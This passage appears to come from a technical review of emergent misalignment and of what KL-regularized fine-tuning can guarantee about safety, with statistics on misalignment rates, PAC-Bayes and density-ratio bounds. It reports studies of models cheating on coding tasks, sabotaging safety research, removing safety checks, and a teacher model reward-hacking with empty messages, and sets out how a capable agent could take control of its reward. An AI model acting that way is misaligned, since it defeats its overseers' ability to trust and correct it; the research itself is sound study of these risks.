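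The control has another possible explanation. A model seldom writes insecure code unprompted but may readily do so on request, so the educational examples are less surprising and may require less change to the model. Nadaf has some evidence against this. When Nadaf added a prompt that made bad behavior expected, the first training step turned away from misaligned answers, even after correcting for the size of the step. This suggests that the framing affects what the model learns as well as how much, though Nadaf did not follow those runs to the end of training.

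Emergent misalignment also occurs in reinforcement learning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Broad misalignment appeared in many of these runs, and more strongly in a version of the model without safety training. Some models' written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona. The researchers suggest that training draws on something already in the model, because a grader's score carries much less information than a complete example answer. Their description of the training does not mention a KL penalty.

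They also came close to measuring the likelihoods in a Bayesian account. They found a feature inside GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they artificially strengthened this feature in the original model, the incorrect advice in their training sets became more probable and nearly all of the correct advice became less probable. So a toxic persona does predict the bad data better, which must be true if the persona account is right.

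Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to cheat makes it misaligned in other ways. Anthropic reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented this, presumably because obeying a request is weak evidence of malice. Wang and colleagues studied a model in the o3-mini family that had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, although it was more deceptive about its tools and more willing to remove safety checks. The persona account is consistent with both results, since cheating may suggest malice or only a habit of cutting corners, but it did not predict which would occur.

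### Removing the persona directions

The strongest causal evidence comes from a July 2026 study by Nadaf, which gave Qwen2.5 the same reply under two descriptions of the speaker, one dangerously reckless and the other careful. Because the reply was identical, differences in the model's internal activity reflected the description of the speaker. Across four unrelated subjects, these differences lay largely along the same few directions, which were all present before any harmful fine-tuning.

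Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activity throughout training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to 0.0 percent, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

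However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad adviser, which would prevent broad misalignment without showing how narrow training spreads. The directions also came from a model already trained as an assistant, so the experiment cannot show that they date from pretraining.

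In another experiment, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one. A Bayesian should learn more about the speaker's character from the mixture, because it rules out narrower explanations such as ignorance of medicine alone. The probabilities of misaligned answers rose slightly more than the effects of the separate subjects could explain. But when a judge scored actual answers, the mixture-trained model's were not reliably worse than the average for models trained on a single subject.

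Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, produced emergent misalignment with data that was false but harmless. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers to math problems, and its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 to over 60 percent as the training answers became more obviously wrong. They then taught models false versions of 12 recent news events. For 11 of the 12, misalignment was lower when the training data came from a detailed world in which the false event had happened than when it came from instructions to assert the event regardless. The researchers attribute the difference to a conflict between what a model says and what it still represents as true. A persona account also fits, since a speaker who says false things is a liar only if they know those things are false.

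### Where the persona account has trouble

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on human-written documents caused less misalignment than fine-tuning on synthetic text based on them. The two should work equally well if villainous text is evidence of a villainous speaker. The researchers searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated misaligned persona features, then added a suitable prompt to each and cleaned up the text without changing its meaning. Among models fine-tuned on these documents, the highest misalignment rate was 4.58 percent, and that model's answers were incoherent 32 percent of the time. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.42 percent with under 10 percent incoherence. Pairs based on random documents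 gave 3.96 percent in the same model, so the documents' content mattered but was not sufficient.

Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning the safety-trained GPT-4o on human-written code and answers made it misaligned only when it also became incoherent. A defender of the persona account can say that a web page about a villain is poor evidence about the Assistant, even if engineers put the page where the Assistant's answer should be. Vetter and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant role. They leave open whether the effect depends on the structure of the answers or on phrasing typical of language models.

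The induced personas are not always coherent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of bad data and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96 percent of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time. Yet in ten tries per question, these last three models gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 92 and 97 percent of the test questions, respectively. A malicious character might well claim to be good, but the persona selection model does not predict which datasets will produce one that does.

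Fine-tuning may also damage the personas, whereas a Bayesian update changes only their weights. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. The original GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19 percent of its answers. This rose to 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Across four model families, the same character's answers to the same question also became less consistent, and the effect was larger after training on insecure code. Accuracy on a general knowledge test did not measurably fall.

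The speed of recovery from misalignment is also hard to reconcile with a literal posterior. Wang and colleagues used 200 benign examples to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. In the two-persona calculation, 6,000 insecure programs supply about 13,800 nats of evidence for the malicious persona, and 200 secure ones supply only 128 nats against it. Bayes's rule also gives the same answer regardless of the order of the evidence, while fine-tuning evidently gives more weight to recent examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes much of the fast recovery in its own experiments to differences in the length of the training answers. Even after the correction for length, models could still cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery, which does not look like accumulating evidence.

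Given these difficulties, explanations based on optimization remain possible. Nadaf describes one in which training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behavior. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to a model's weights than becoming misaligned on one subject. Both could be true of a model that also represents personas. It is hard to choose between the explanations with current tests, partly because misalignment rates shift substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes.

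### A KL penalty as a defence

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of bad answers, with and without a KL penalty of strength 0.1 for moving away from the original model. They used supervised fine-tuning and calculated the divergence on the training texts, whereas in reinforcement learning it is calculated on text that the model writes itself. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the trained subject.

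| Training data | General, no penalty | General, with penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty cut broad misalignment by at least 90 percent on every dataset and narrow misalignment by 31 to 62 percent. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent. The penalty also prevented some harmless learning. On algebra problems that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic symbols, models trained without the penalty got 30 to 38 percent right, while models trained with it got at most 1 percent. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew.

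The algebra does not explain why a penalty on one subject should protect others. If a careless programmer and a malicious one would write the same insecure program, the divergence on coding prompts is the same whichever persona gains weight. The penalty may have worked by limiting how much the model learned overall, which would also explain the lower rates on the trained subjects. A fair test would compare the penalized run with a shorter, unpenalized run that had learned to give just as much bad advice.

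A more direct approach is to measure the divergence on prompts where the personas would behave differently. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues did this in *Selective Generalization*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on harmful medical advice and applied the KL penalty to about 300 separate examples of good behavior. Mixing those examples into the training data instead did not improve general alignment. The penalty gave a better trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned elsewhere, but did not eliminate it. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misalignment back.

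None of these experiments tests the penalty against emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues made only one reinforcement learning comparison, on ordinary mathematics problems, where a penalty of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 percent. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that a larger KL penalty only partly prevented models from losing skills at other tasks, and that averaging the weights of the models before and after training worked much better. The small penalties common in reasoning training would probably protect less, since the tilted policy would almost always write insecure code if the grader rewarded it.

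### What the worst-case reading predicts

The worst-case reading does not predict whether bad training on one subject will spread to another. Its adversary alters rewards, and training computes no rewards for prompts it does not use. The adversary in Hahami and colleagues acts on an uncertain reward, but it too works on each pair of prompt and response separately, so nothing in the construction links an error about code to an answer about politics.

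The change-of-measure inequality still applies to a new prompt if someone measures the divergence there. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer to some question 0.1 percent of the time. If the fine-tuned policy gives one 20 percent of the time, its divergence from the reference policy on that question must be at least 0.88 nats. If the divergence is only 0.1 nats, the rate cannot exceed about 3.7 percent. A small divergence on coding prompts does not limit the rate of harmful answers to this question, and sampling-based generalization bounds extend a measurement only to further prompts from the same source.

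This fits a second experiment, in which Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. The user in the training data always proposed the right answer, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong about other subjects. Several methods, including a KL penalty, used examples of good behavior to prevent this. Only examples about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on that subject, and examples about capital cities did not.

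## What each reading can prove about safety

To call a model safe, engineers need a claim about outputs they have never seen. They can prove such a claim mathematically, but only from assumptions. Of the four guarantees relevant to KL-regularized fine-tuning, PAC-Bayes bounds and the worst-case guarantee limit an average score. The other two, a cap on the KL divergence and the formula for the tilted policy, limit the probability of a harmful output, which is usually the bigger worry.

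### PAC-Bayes bounds

Suppose an engineer tests 100 saved versions of a model on the same 1,000 prompts and keeps the one that fails least often. Its measured failure rate is probably too low, because the choice depended partly on luck with those prompts. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": the bound holds with high probability and up to a stated margin. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999) proves bounds of this kind for learners that start from a prior. The bounds hold for any prior if the data points are independent draws from one source.

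Let θ be a model's parameters, L(θ) its failure rate over all prompts from some source, and L̂(θ) its failure rate on n sampled prompts. Let P be a prior distribution over parameters and Q the distribution over parameters that the engineer ends up with. For any positive λ chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

E_Q[L] ≤ E_Q[L̂] + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))/λ

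Olivier Catoni developed this form of the bound, and the monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) treats it at length. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a short proof from the change-of-measure inequality. Put λ(L − L̂) in place of Δ/β, and use Q and P in place of the two policies:

λ·E_Q[L − L̂] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λ(L − L̂))]

The last term is an exponential moment, like the one that defines the robust set, and random sampling keeps it small. For any fixed θ, L̂ is the average of n independent results between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that exp(λ(L − L̂)) has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/(8n)) over possible samples. The engineer fixed P before drawing the sample, so this limit still holds after averaging over P. A positive quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. So with probability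 at least 1 − δ, the last term is at most λ²/(8n) + log(1/δ), and dividing by λ gives the bound.

With the best choice of λ, the margin between the true and measured rates is

√((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)) / (2n))

If P gives each of the 100 saved versions equal weight and Q puts all its weight on the winner, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. At 95 percent confidence, the winner's true failure rate is then at most 6.2 percentage points above its measured rate. If the engineer had picked one version before testing, the margin would have been 3.9 points.

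This bound holds even if the prior is poor, though a poor prior makes the divergence large and the bound weak. The posterior reading of fine-tuning provides no such protection against a poor prior, because the tilted policy keeps any fault in π0 that the reward does not correct.

Alquier also shows that the Q with the lowest bound is a Gibbs posterior, proportional to P·exp(−λL̂). The tilted policy has the same form, but KL-regularized fine-tuning does not minimize a PAC-Bayes bound, because Q and P are distributions over parameters, while π and π0 are distributions over replies. A single set of trained weights has infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior over weights, even if the model's replies diverge from those of π0 by only 0.1 nats. The divergence that engineers track during fine-tuning therefore can't replace the one in the bound.

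### A PAC-Bayes bound for a real language model

For large models, the divergence over parameters is usually so large that the bound doesn't rule out any failure rate. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoided this by compressing what the model had learned and using a prior that gives higher probability to model changes with shorter descriptions. Each bit of description adds about 0.69 nats to the divergence.

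They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with automatic checks and no KL penalty. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first, using very few trainable parameters, and rounded each parameter to one of five levels. The compressed copy kept 84 to 97 percent of the first model's performance. By their formula, with 450,000 training prompts, a margin of 7 percentage points allows a change of about 6,300 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

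On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's, so training had certainly improved performance on new prompts of the same kind. These results did not depend on the KL penalty.

For a safety claim, a fresh test set is simpler. If nobody used the test prompts to train or choose the model, the divergence term disappears, and 4,096 prompts give a margin of 1.9 points for any model, compressed or not. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that their original bound doesn't apply to prompts from a new source, but that a labelled sample from that source gives a new bound. They leave environments that change after training, such as live tools, to future work.

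Neither method is good at certifying that something almost never happens. With the formula for a fresh test set, reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion prompts. Counting failures directly takes far fewer. If a model produces no harmful output in n independent trials, its rate of harmful output is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so a claim of one in a million requires about 3 million clean trials. The judge must also recognise every harmful output, and the trials must resemble actual use.

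### A bound for RLHF with a faulty reward

With a learned reward, a model can score well on new prompts and still be bad, since the score itself may be wrong. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, released in February 2026, adds this problem to the PAC-Bayes bound. It limits the gap between the penalized objective that engineers measure and the same objective under the true reward. The limit has three parts:

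- a sampling error, from testing on finitely many prompts and replies
- a reward error, from using the reward model on replies unlike those it learned from
- a clipping error, because training code often cuts off extreme values of log(π/π0) at some threshold τ

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, β is 0.05 and τ is 10. An engineer tests 100 saved versions on 10,000 prompts, with four replies per prompt, and keeps the best version. At 95 percent confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.066.

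The limit on the reward error is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a coverage factor. If that distribution consists of π0's replies to the same prompts, the coverage factor is

√(E_π0[(π/π0)²])

This factor is at least exp(KL(π‖π0)/2), because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1, the reward error term is at least 0.27 for a policy 2 nats from π0. At 4.6 nats the term is at least 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. At 10 nats, a distance that Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n sampling, the term is at least 14.8.

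A small divergence doesn't ensure a small coverage factor either. The policy that produced extreme outputs 1 percent of the time has a coverage factor of 316, even though it was only 0.15 nats from its reference policy. The bound is tighter when no output becomes much more common. In the three-output example with β = 1, if the whole reward of C is spurious, the reward error term is 0.53, slightly above the 0.51 that the change-of-measure inequality gave earlier.

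The reward model's error relative to the true reward is also hard to know. According to the paper, engineers typically cannot observe it from preference comparisons. More test prompts reduce the sampling error but leave the other two parts unchanged. Even if engineers knew every term, the result would only limit an average, and a policy with an excellent average reward can still occasionally do something terrible.

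### Evidence for the worst-case guarantee

The worst-case guarantee comes from putting the reward error Δ into the same inequality. If the average of exp(Δ/β) under π0 is at most 1, the policy's true expected reward is at least J(π). Brekelmans and colleagues call this a form of "zero-shot" generalization because it covers new rewards without new training. Independent sampling bounds the exponential moment in the PAC-Bayes proof, but nothing bounds it here, so the guarantee depends on assuming that it is small enough.

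Engineers could replace part of the assumption with evidence. Suppose the training reward and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, so that no error exceeds 1. Careful judges re-score n outputs of π0 and find none that the reward model overrated. With 95 percent confidence, overrated outputs then make up at most about 3/n of the total. Even if every one of them is overrated by the full 1, the change-of-measure inequality gives

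E_π[true reward] ≥ J(π) − β log(1 + (3/n)(exp(1/β) − 1))

The table shows the last term, which is the amount engineers must subtract from J(π) to allow for overrated outputs the judges never saw.

| β | 1,000 outputs re-scored | 100,000 outputs | 10 million outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

At β = 0.1, checking 100,000 outputs sampled from π0 would support a useful worst-case guarantee. At β = 0.01, even ten million would leave most of the reward in doubt, because the exponential gives enormous weight to any overrated output the sample missed. Sampling can therefore support the guarantee when the penalty is strong, but hardly at all at the penalty strengths common in reasoning training.

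The evidence also depends on the judges. If they miss the same errors as the reward model, checking ten million outputs will not reveal those errors. Other evidence might be better at small β, such as a proof that the scoring program is correct for a whole class of answers. Labelling outputs that training is likely to favour, as Dandapanthula and colleagues do, would also help.

Severe harm is especially hard for the worst-case guarantee to cover. At β = 0.1, the adversary can cut the reward of a one-in-a-million output by at most 1.4 points. If the output is so dangerous that its true reward is 10 points below the reward model's score, the true reward function lies outside the robust set and the guarantee does not apply.

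### What a limit on the KL divergence allows

Engineers can measure how far a policy has moved from π0 without knowing anything about the true reward. It would be convenient if a small divergence kept harmful outputs rare. Let p0 be the probability of some kind of harmful output under π0, and p its probability under π. If we sort outputs only into harmful and harmless, the divergence between the two policies cannot increase, so

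p·log(p/p0) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p0)) ≤ KL(π‖π0)

The largest p that satisfies this is the tightest possible limit, because a policy can reach it by raising the total probability of harmful outputs to p and keeping everything else in proportion.

| KL(π‖π0) in nats | Highest harmful rate if p0 is one in a million | Highest harmful rate if p0 is one in ten thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.38% |
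| 0.1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 10 | 76% | 100% |

A policy only 1 nat from π0 can therefore turn a one-in-a-million event into one that happens almost a tenth of the time. Lowering the harm's probability under π0 helps little. Even if that probability were one in a trillion, a policy within 1 nat could still produce the harm 4.3 percent of the time. KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π0, so a huge increase in the probability of a small share of outputs adds little to it. Keeping a one-in-a-million harm below one in ten thousand would require limiting the divergence to about 0.0004 nats.

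These figures describe the worst policy within each limit. A policy trained for an unrelated purpose would probably not use all of its divergence on one kind of harm. But if the reward happens to favour that harm, training moves the policy toward it, so a safety claim has to cover this case.

The same problem arises in copyright, where the harm is reproducing a protected work. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. They call the first model near access-free if its outputs stay within k bits of the safe model's (a bit is 0.69 nats). One version of their definition limits the largest value of log(π/π0) to k bits, where π0 is the safe model. Under this density-ratio bound, no kind of output can be more than 2^k times as common as under the safe model.

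Another version limits only the KL divergence. Vyas and colleagues prove a similar result for it, but only if log(π/π0) stays close to its average on nearly all of π's outputs. Their upper bound on the probability of harmful outputs then includes the probability of the exceptions. The worst policy within 1 nat of π0 shows why the condition is needed. Its log ratio is 11.5 on the harmful outputs and −0.1 on the rest. The harmful outputs are themselves the exceptions, so the result only guarantees that they make up at most about 9.5 percent of the policy's outputs.

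*Anchored Decoding* (2026) works with a safe model trained only on permissively licensed text and a stronger model that might reproduce protected work. Its guarantee mainly uses the KL version, applied to whole sequences of tokens. If the limit is 10 nats and the safe model would answer some prompt with a protected passage with probability exp(−100), the limit alone would still allow that passage in about 10 percent of replies to the prompt.

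### Checking the density ratio

Engineers can check the extra condition when they have access to both models' probabilities. They sample replies from π and calculate log(π/π0) for each. For any threshold t,

p ≤ exp(t)·p0 + (probability under π that the log ratio exceeds t)

Suppose we sample 30,000 replies from the trained policy, and none has a log probability ratio (trained to reference) above t = 5. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.01 percent of the policy's replies exceed that threshold. A harm that occurs in one in a million replies from the reference model can then occur in at most about 0.025 percent of the trained policy's replies, compared with the 9.5 percent that a KL divergence of 1 nat allows. This check doesn't require knowing the true reward, and it works for any trained policy.

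Long replies make the guarantee much weaker. If fine-tuning makes each token of a 1,000-token reply 2 percent more likely, the whole reply becomes about 400 million times more likely, a log ratio of about 20. Harmless changes in wording can therefore use up the entire allowed increase. Engineers could group replies by meaning and compare the probabilities of the groups, but they would need a reliable way to do the grouping.

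*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes a limit on π/π0 for every policy within a given KL divergence. It needs this limit to prove how quickly RLHF improves with more preference data. With a finite number of outputs, some limit always exists, but it may be huge. For the worst policy within 1 nat, the ratio is 95,000. The paper's error bounds contain the limit as a factor, so their strength depends heavily on this assumption.

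Even a strict density-ratio bound limits a model only relative to what the safe model does on the same prompt. Vyas and colleagues point out that if a prompt contains a protected text and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will repeat it too, which they consider reasonable. But *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the density-ratio definition and still enable verbatim copying.

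The rate of harmful replies under the reference policy can also be higher than people think. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. When the models generated the most likely token at each step, Phi-4 answered 1.0 percent of the requests harmfully and Llama-3.1-8B 1.6 percent. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 27.1 percent of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 74.0 percent.

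Even when none of the 10,000 replies sampled for a request is harmful, the samples show only that the rate of harmful replies is below about 3 in 10,000. A policy 1 nat away in KL divergence could raise a rate of 3 in 10,000 to 18 percent. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful replies by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one prompt is weak evidence about another prompt with nearly the same meaning.

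### What the exact tilted policy guarantees

If training reaches the tilted policy and all rewards lie in a range of width R, the density ratio is at most exp(R/β). The tilted policy multiplies an output's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β)/Z, where r is the output's reward. Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, so it is at least the value of exp(r/β) at the lowest reward. The highest reward exceeds the lowest by at most R, which gives the bound.

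With R = 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than about 22,000 times as common, so a one-in-a-million harm can rise to at most 2.2 percent. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 10^43, and the bound no longer limits the harm. To guarantee that the harm stays below one in ten thousand, β would have to be at least 0.22.

This limit holds however wrong the reward is, even if it gives the harmful output the top score and everything else the lowest. Engineers don't have to assume the range R, because they can clip a reward model's scores to a fixed range.

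The posterior reading suggests a sharper limit than the one based on R and β. If a condition holds for a fraction A of π0's outputs, conditioning on it can multiply the probability of any output by at most 1/A. Fine-tuning on an automatic check that π0 passes one time in four can therefore make a harmful output at most four times as common, even at β = 0.01 or lower. A one-in-a-million harm rises to at most four in a million, whereas the limit based on R and β rules nothing out. If π0 passes only one time in a thousand, the factor is at most 1,000. For other rewards, the maximum factor is exp((highest reward − certainty equivalent)/β).

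This is the strongest safety guarantee that the posterior reading offers, but it depends on training reaching π*, and even a small gap can weaken it greatly. In the earlier measurements by Zhao and colleagues, policies trained with PPO ended about 1 nat from their targets on two tasks. If the tilted policy produces some harm 2.2 percent of the time, a policy 1 nat away from it could produce the same harm about 44 percent of the time.

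A developer can avoid relying on training by controlling how the system samples its outputs. Rejection sampling can draw from π* this way, but it discards many drafts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a procedure that uses several models and works even if no one knows which of them are safe. It either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is comparable to that of the safest models. It abstains too often to be useful unless the safe models overlap enough in the outputs they would produce.

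### How the premises compare

| Guarantee | What it limits | What must be true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | Average failure rate or reward on new prompts from the same source | Independent test prompts, correct scoring, and a prior over parameters fixed before the test | A margin of 6.2 points for the best of 100 versions tested on 1,000 prompts |
| Worst-case reward | Average true reward of any policy | The actual reward errors lie in the robust set | True reward of at least J(π) |
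| KL limit | Probability of a harmful output under any policy | A measured divergence and a known harmful rate under π0 | One in a million can become 9.5% at 1 nat and 76% at 10 nats |
| Exact tilted policy | Probability of a harmful output | Training reaches π*, rewards have range R, and the harmful rate under π0 is known | One in a million can become 2.2% at R = 1 and β = 0.1, but the bound is empty at β = 0.01 |

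The premises of PAC-Bayes are the easiest for engineers to satisfy, because they choose the prior and draw the test prompts themselves. The KL limit requires only measurements, but it allows so much harm that it is seldom useful alone. The other two can give stronger results, but training does not ensure the conditions they require. One requires small enough reward errors, and the other requires training to reach the exact optimum.

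Calling the trained model a posterior does not establish any of these premises. Suppose 5 percent of π0's answers contain subtly wrong medical advice, and 25 percent of its answers pass an automatic check. If all the wrong answers pass, conditioning on a pass raises their share to 20 percent. The update is correct, but the prior included the wrong answers and the check did not exclude them. A check that rejected all of them would have reduced their share to zero.

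Calling the model robust has the same limitation. If the reward model's actual errors lie outside the robust set, the KL penalty still discourages the policy from moving far from the reference model, but the minimum reward is no longer guaranteed.

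## When the reference model only imitates trusted people

Every guarantee so far compares the fine-tuned policy with π0, so it is of little use if π0 is untrustworthy. The usual reason for trusting π0 is that it learned to predict what people write, and people seldom write anything catastrophic. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, test this reasoning in a favourable case, where π0 is a Bayesian prediction of people whom we trust to avoid some particular disaster. They find that a policy can stay close to the prediction without staying close to the people, even if the prediction is as good as the data allows.

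### Close to the imitator, far from the people

In their two-outcome counterexample, the trusted people's policy τ never takes a certain action, but the imitator π0 takes it with probability 0.5 percent. The imitator is excellent by the usual standard, since KL(τ‖π0) is only 0.005 nats. A fine-tuned policy π that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(π‖τ) is infinite because π sometimes takes the action that the trusted people never take.

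KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a fine-tuned policy π can be far from the trusted people's policy τ even when both have a small KL divergence from the imitator π0. Training the imitator reduces KL(τ‖π0), which barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to an action people never take. Fine-tuning then limits KL(π‖π0), but a policy within 1 nat of this imitator could take that action 30 percent of the time.

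With more data, the imitator would learn to give the action a probability below 0.5 percent in familiar situations, but the paper's main theorem is about unfamiliar ones.

### Why more data hardly helps

The theorem uses an idealized predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that might be generating the people's behaviour. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, and Bayes's rule updates the weights as data arrives. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

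Let E be an event that has never happened in the data but that a short program can recognize, such as the agent being about to email the White House. For any program that predicts the people well, we can write a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The variant needs extra code to recognize E, define the reward and search for the policy. If this code takes Δ bits, the variant starts with 2^(−Δ) of the original program's weight.

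Because E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions so far. Bayes's rule therefore leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, however much data the imitator has seen. Every program has such a variant, so when E first happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-seeking. For a policy π that does seek reward from then on, this gives

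KL(π‖π0) ≤ Δ·log 2

or about 0.69 nats per bit. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser limit.) The limit covers everything the agent does afterwards, because the cost comes from the switch. Once the agent has switched, the imitator increasingly expects it to continue.

The limit doesn't depend on how the people behaved or on how long the imitator watched them. Data matters only because a longer record contains more events, so a simple event that is missing from it becomes harder to find. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event "It is now step T", which happens only once and has a very short description for some values of T. After a billion steps, for example, the next power of two is 2^30, about 74 million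 steps away, and a program can specify it with little more than the number 30. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How worrying this is depends on Δ. Cohen and colleagues say that the fixed part of the extra code, which includes a search procedure and Bayes's rule, is small. Even so, if Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, and a budget of 20 nats per conversation would not cover it. A chatbot that starts afresh in every conversation would also have to use part of its budget on the switch each time. An agent that runs continuously, however, can save its budget by imitating people until E happens. If the budget grows by 0.01 nats per step, the agent can save 10,000 nats over a million steps.

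The theorem shows that a policy can get near-maximal reward with only a small KL divergence from the reference model, but it doesn't show that this is harmful. For that, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that the surest way for a very capable agent to keep its reward high would be to take control of the reward away from people. They also show that it would be worse to replace KL with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a total variation limit, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even when the reference policy is exactly that of the trusted people.

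The danger comes from optimizing against the imitator. If we only sampled from it, behaviour with a weight of 2^(−Δ) would almost never appear. Accordingly, Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that advanced imitators of humans could cause extinction. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also defends a system that only predicts. Under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, Bengio proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that does more than a set amount of harm when deployed with safeguards. Bengio adds that people could still use the predictor as part of an agent. The theorem on reward-seeking covers that case.

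### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then close to the state of the art. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning changed only the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens.

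The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty but could not find a strength that worked. The teacher either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. So they built a policy network that keeps to a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns are short, so more of them fit into a conversation, and each one added another 0.5 to the reward. The teacher also changed from double to single spacing, which made room for more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns, after which Mixtral also assigned high probability to more empty turns. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly its whole budget on switching to empty turns but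 only partly succeeded.

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the budgets the same, which halved the divergence per token. Empty replies nonetheless remained about as common with the 10-nat budget and became more common with the 20-nat budget. The researchers advise engineers to watch the total divergence, because a low average per token can hide a permanent change in behaviour.

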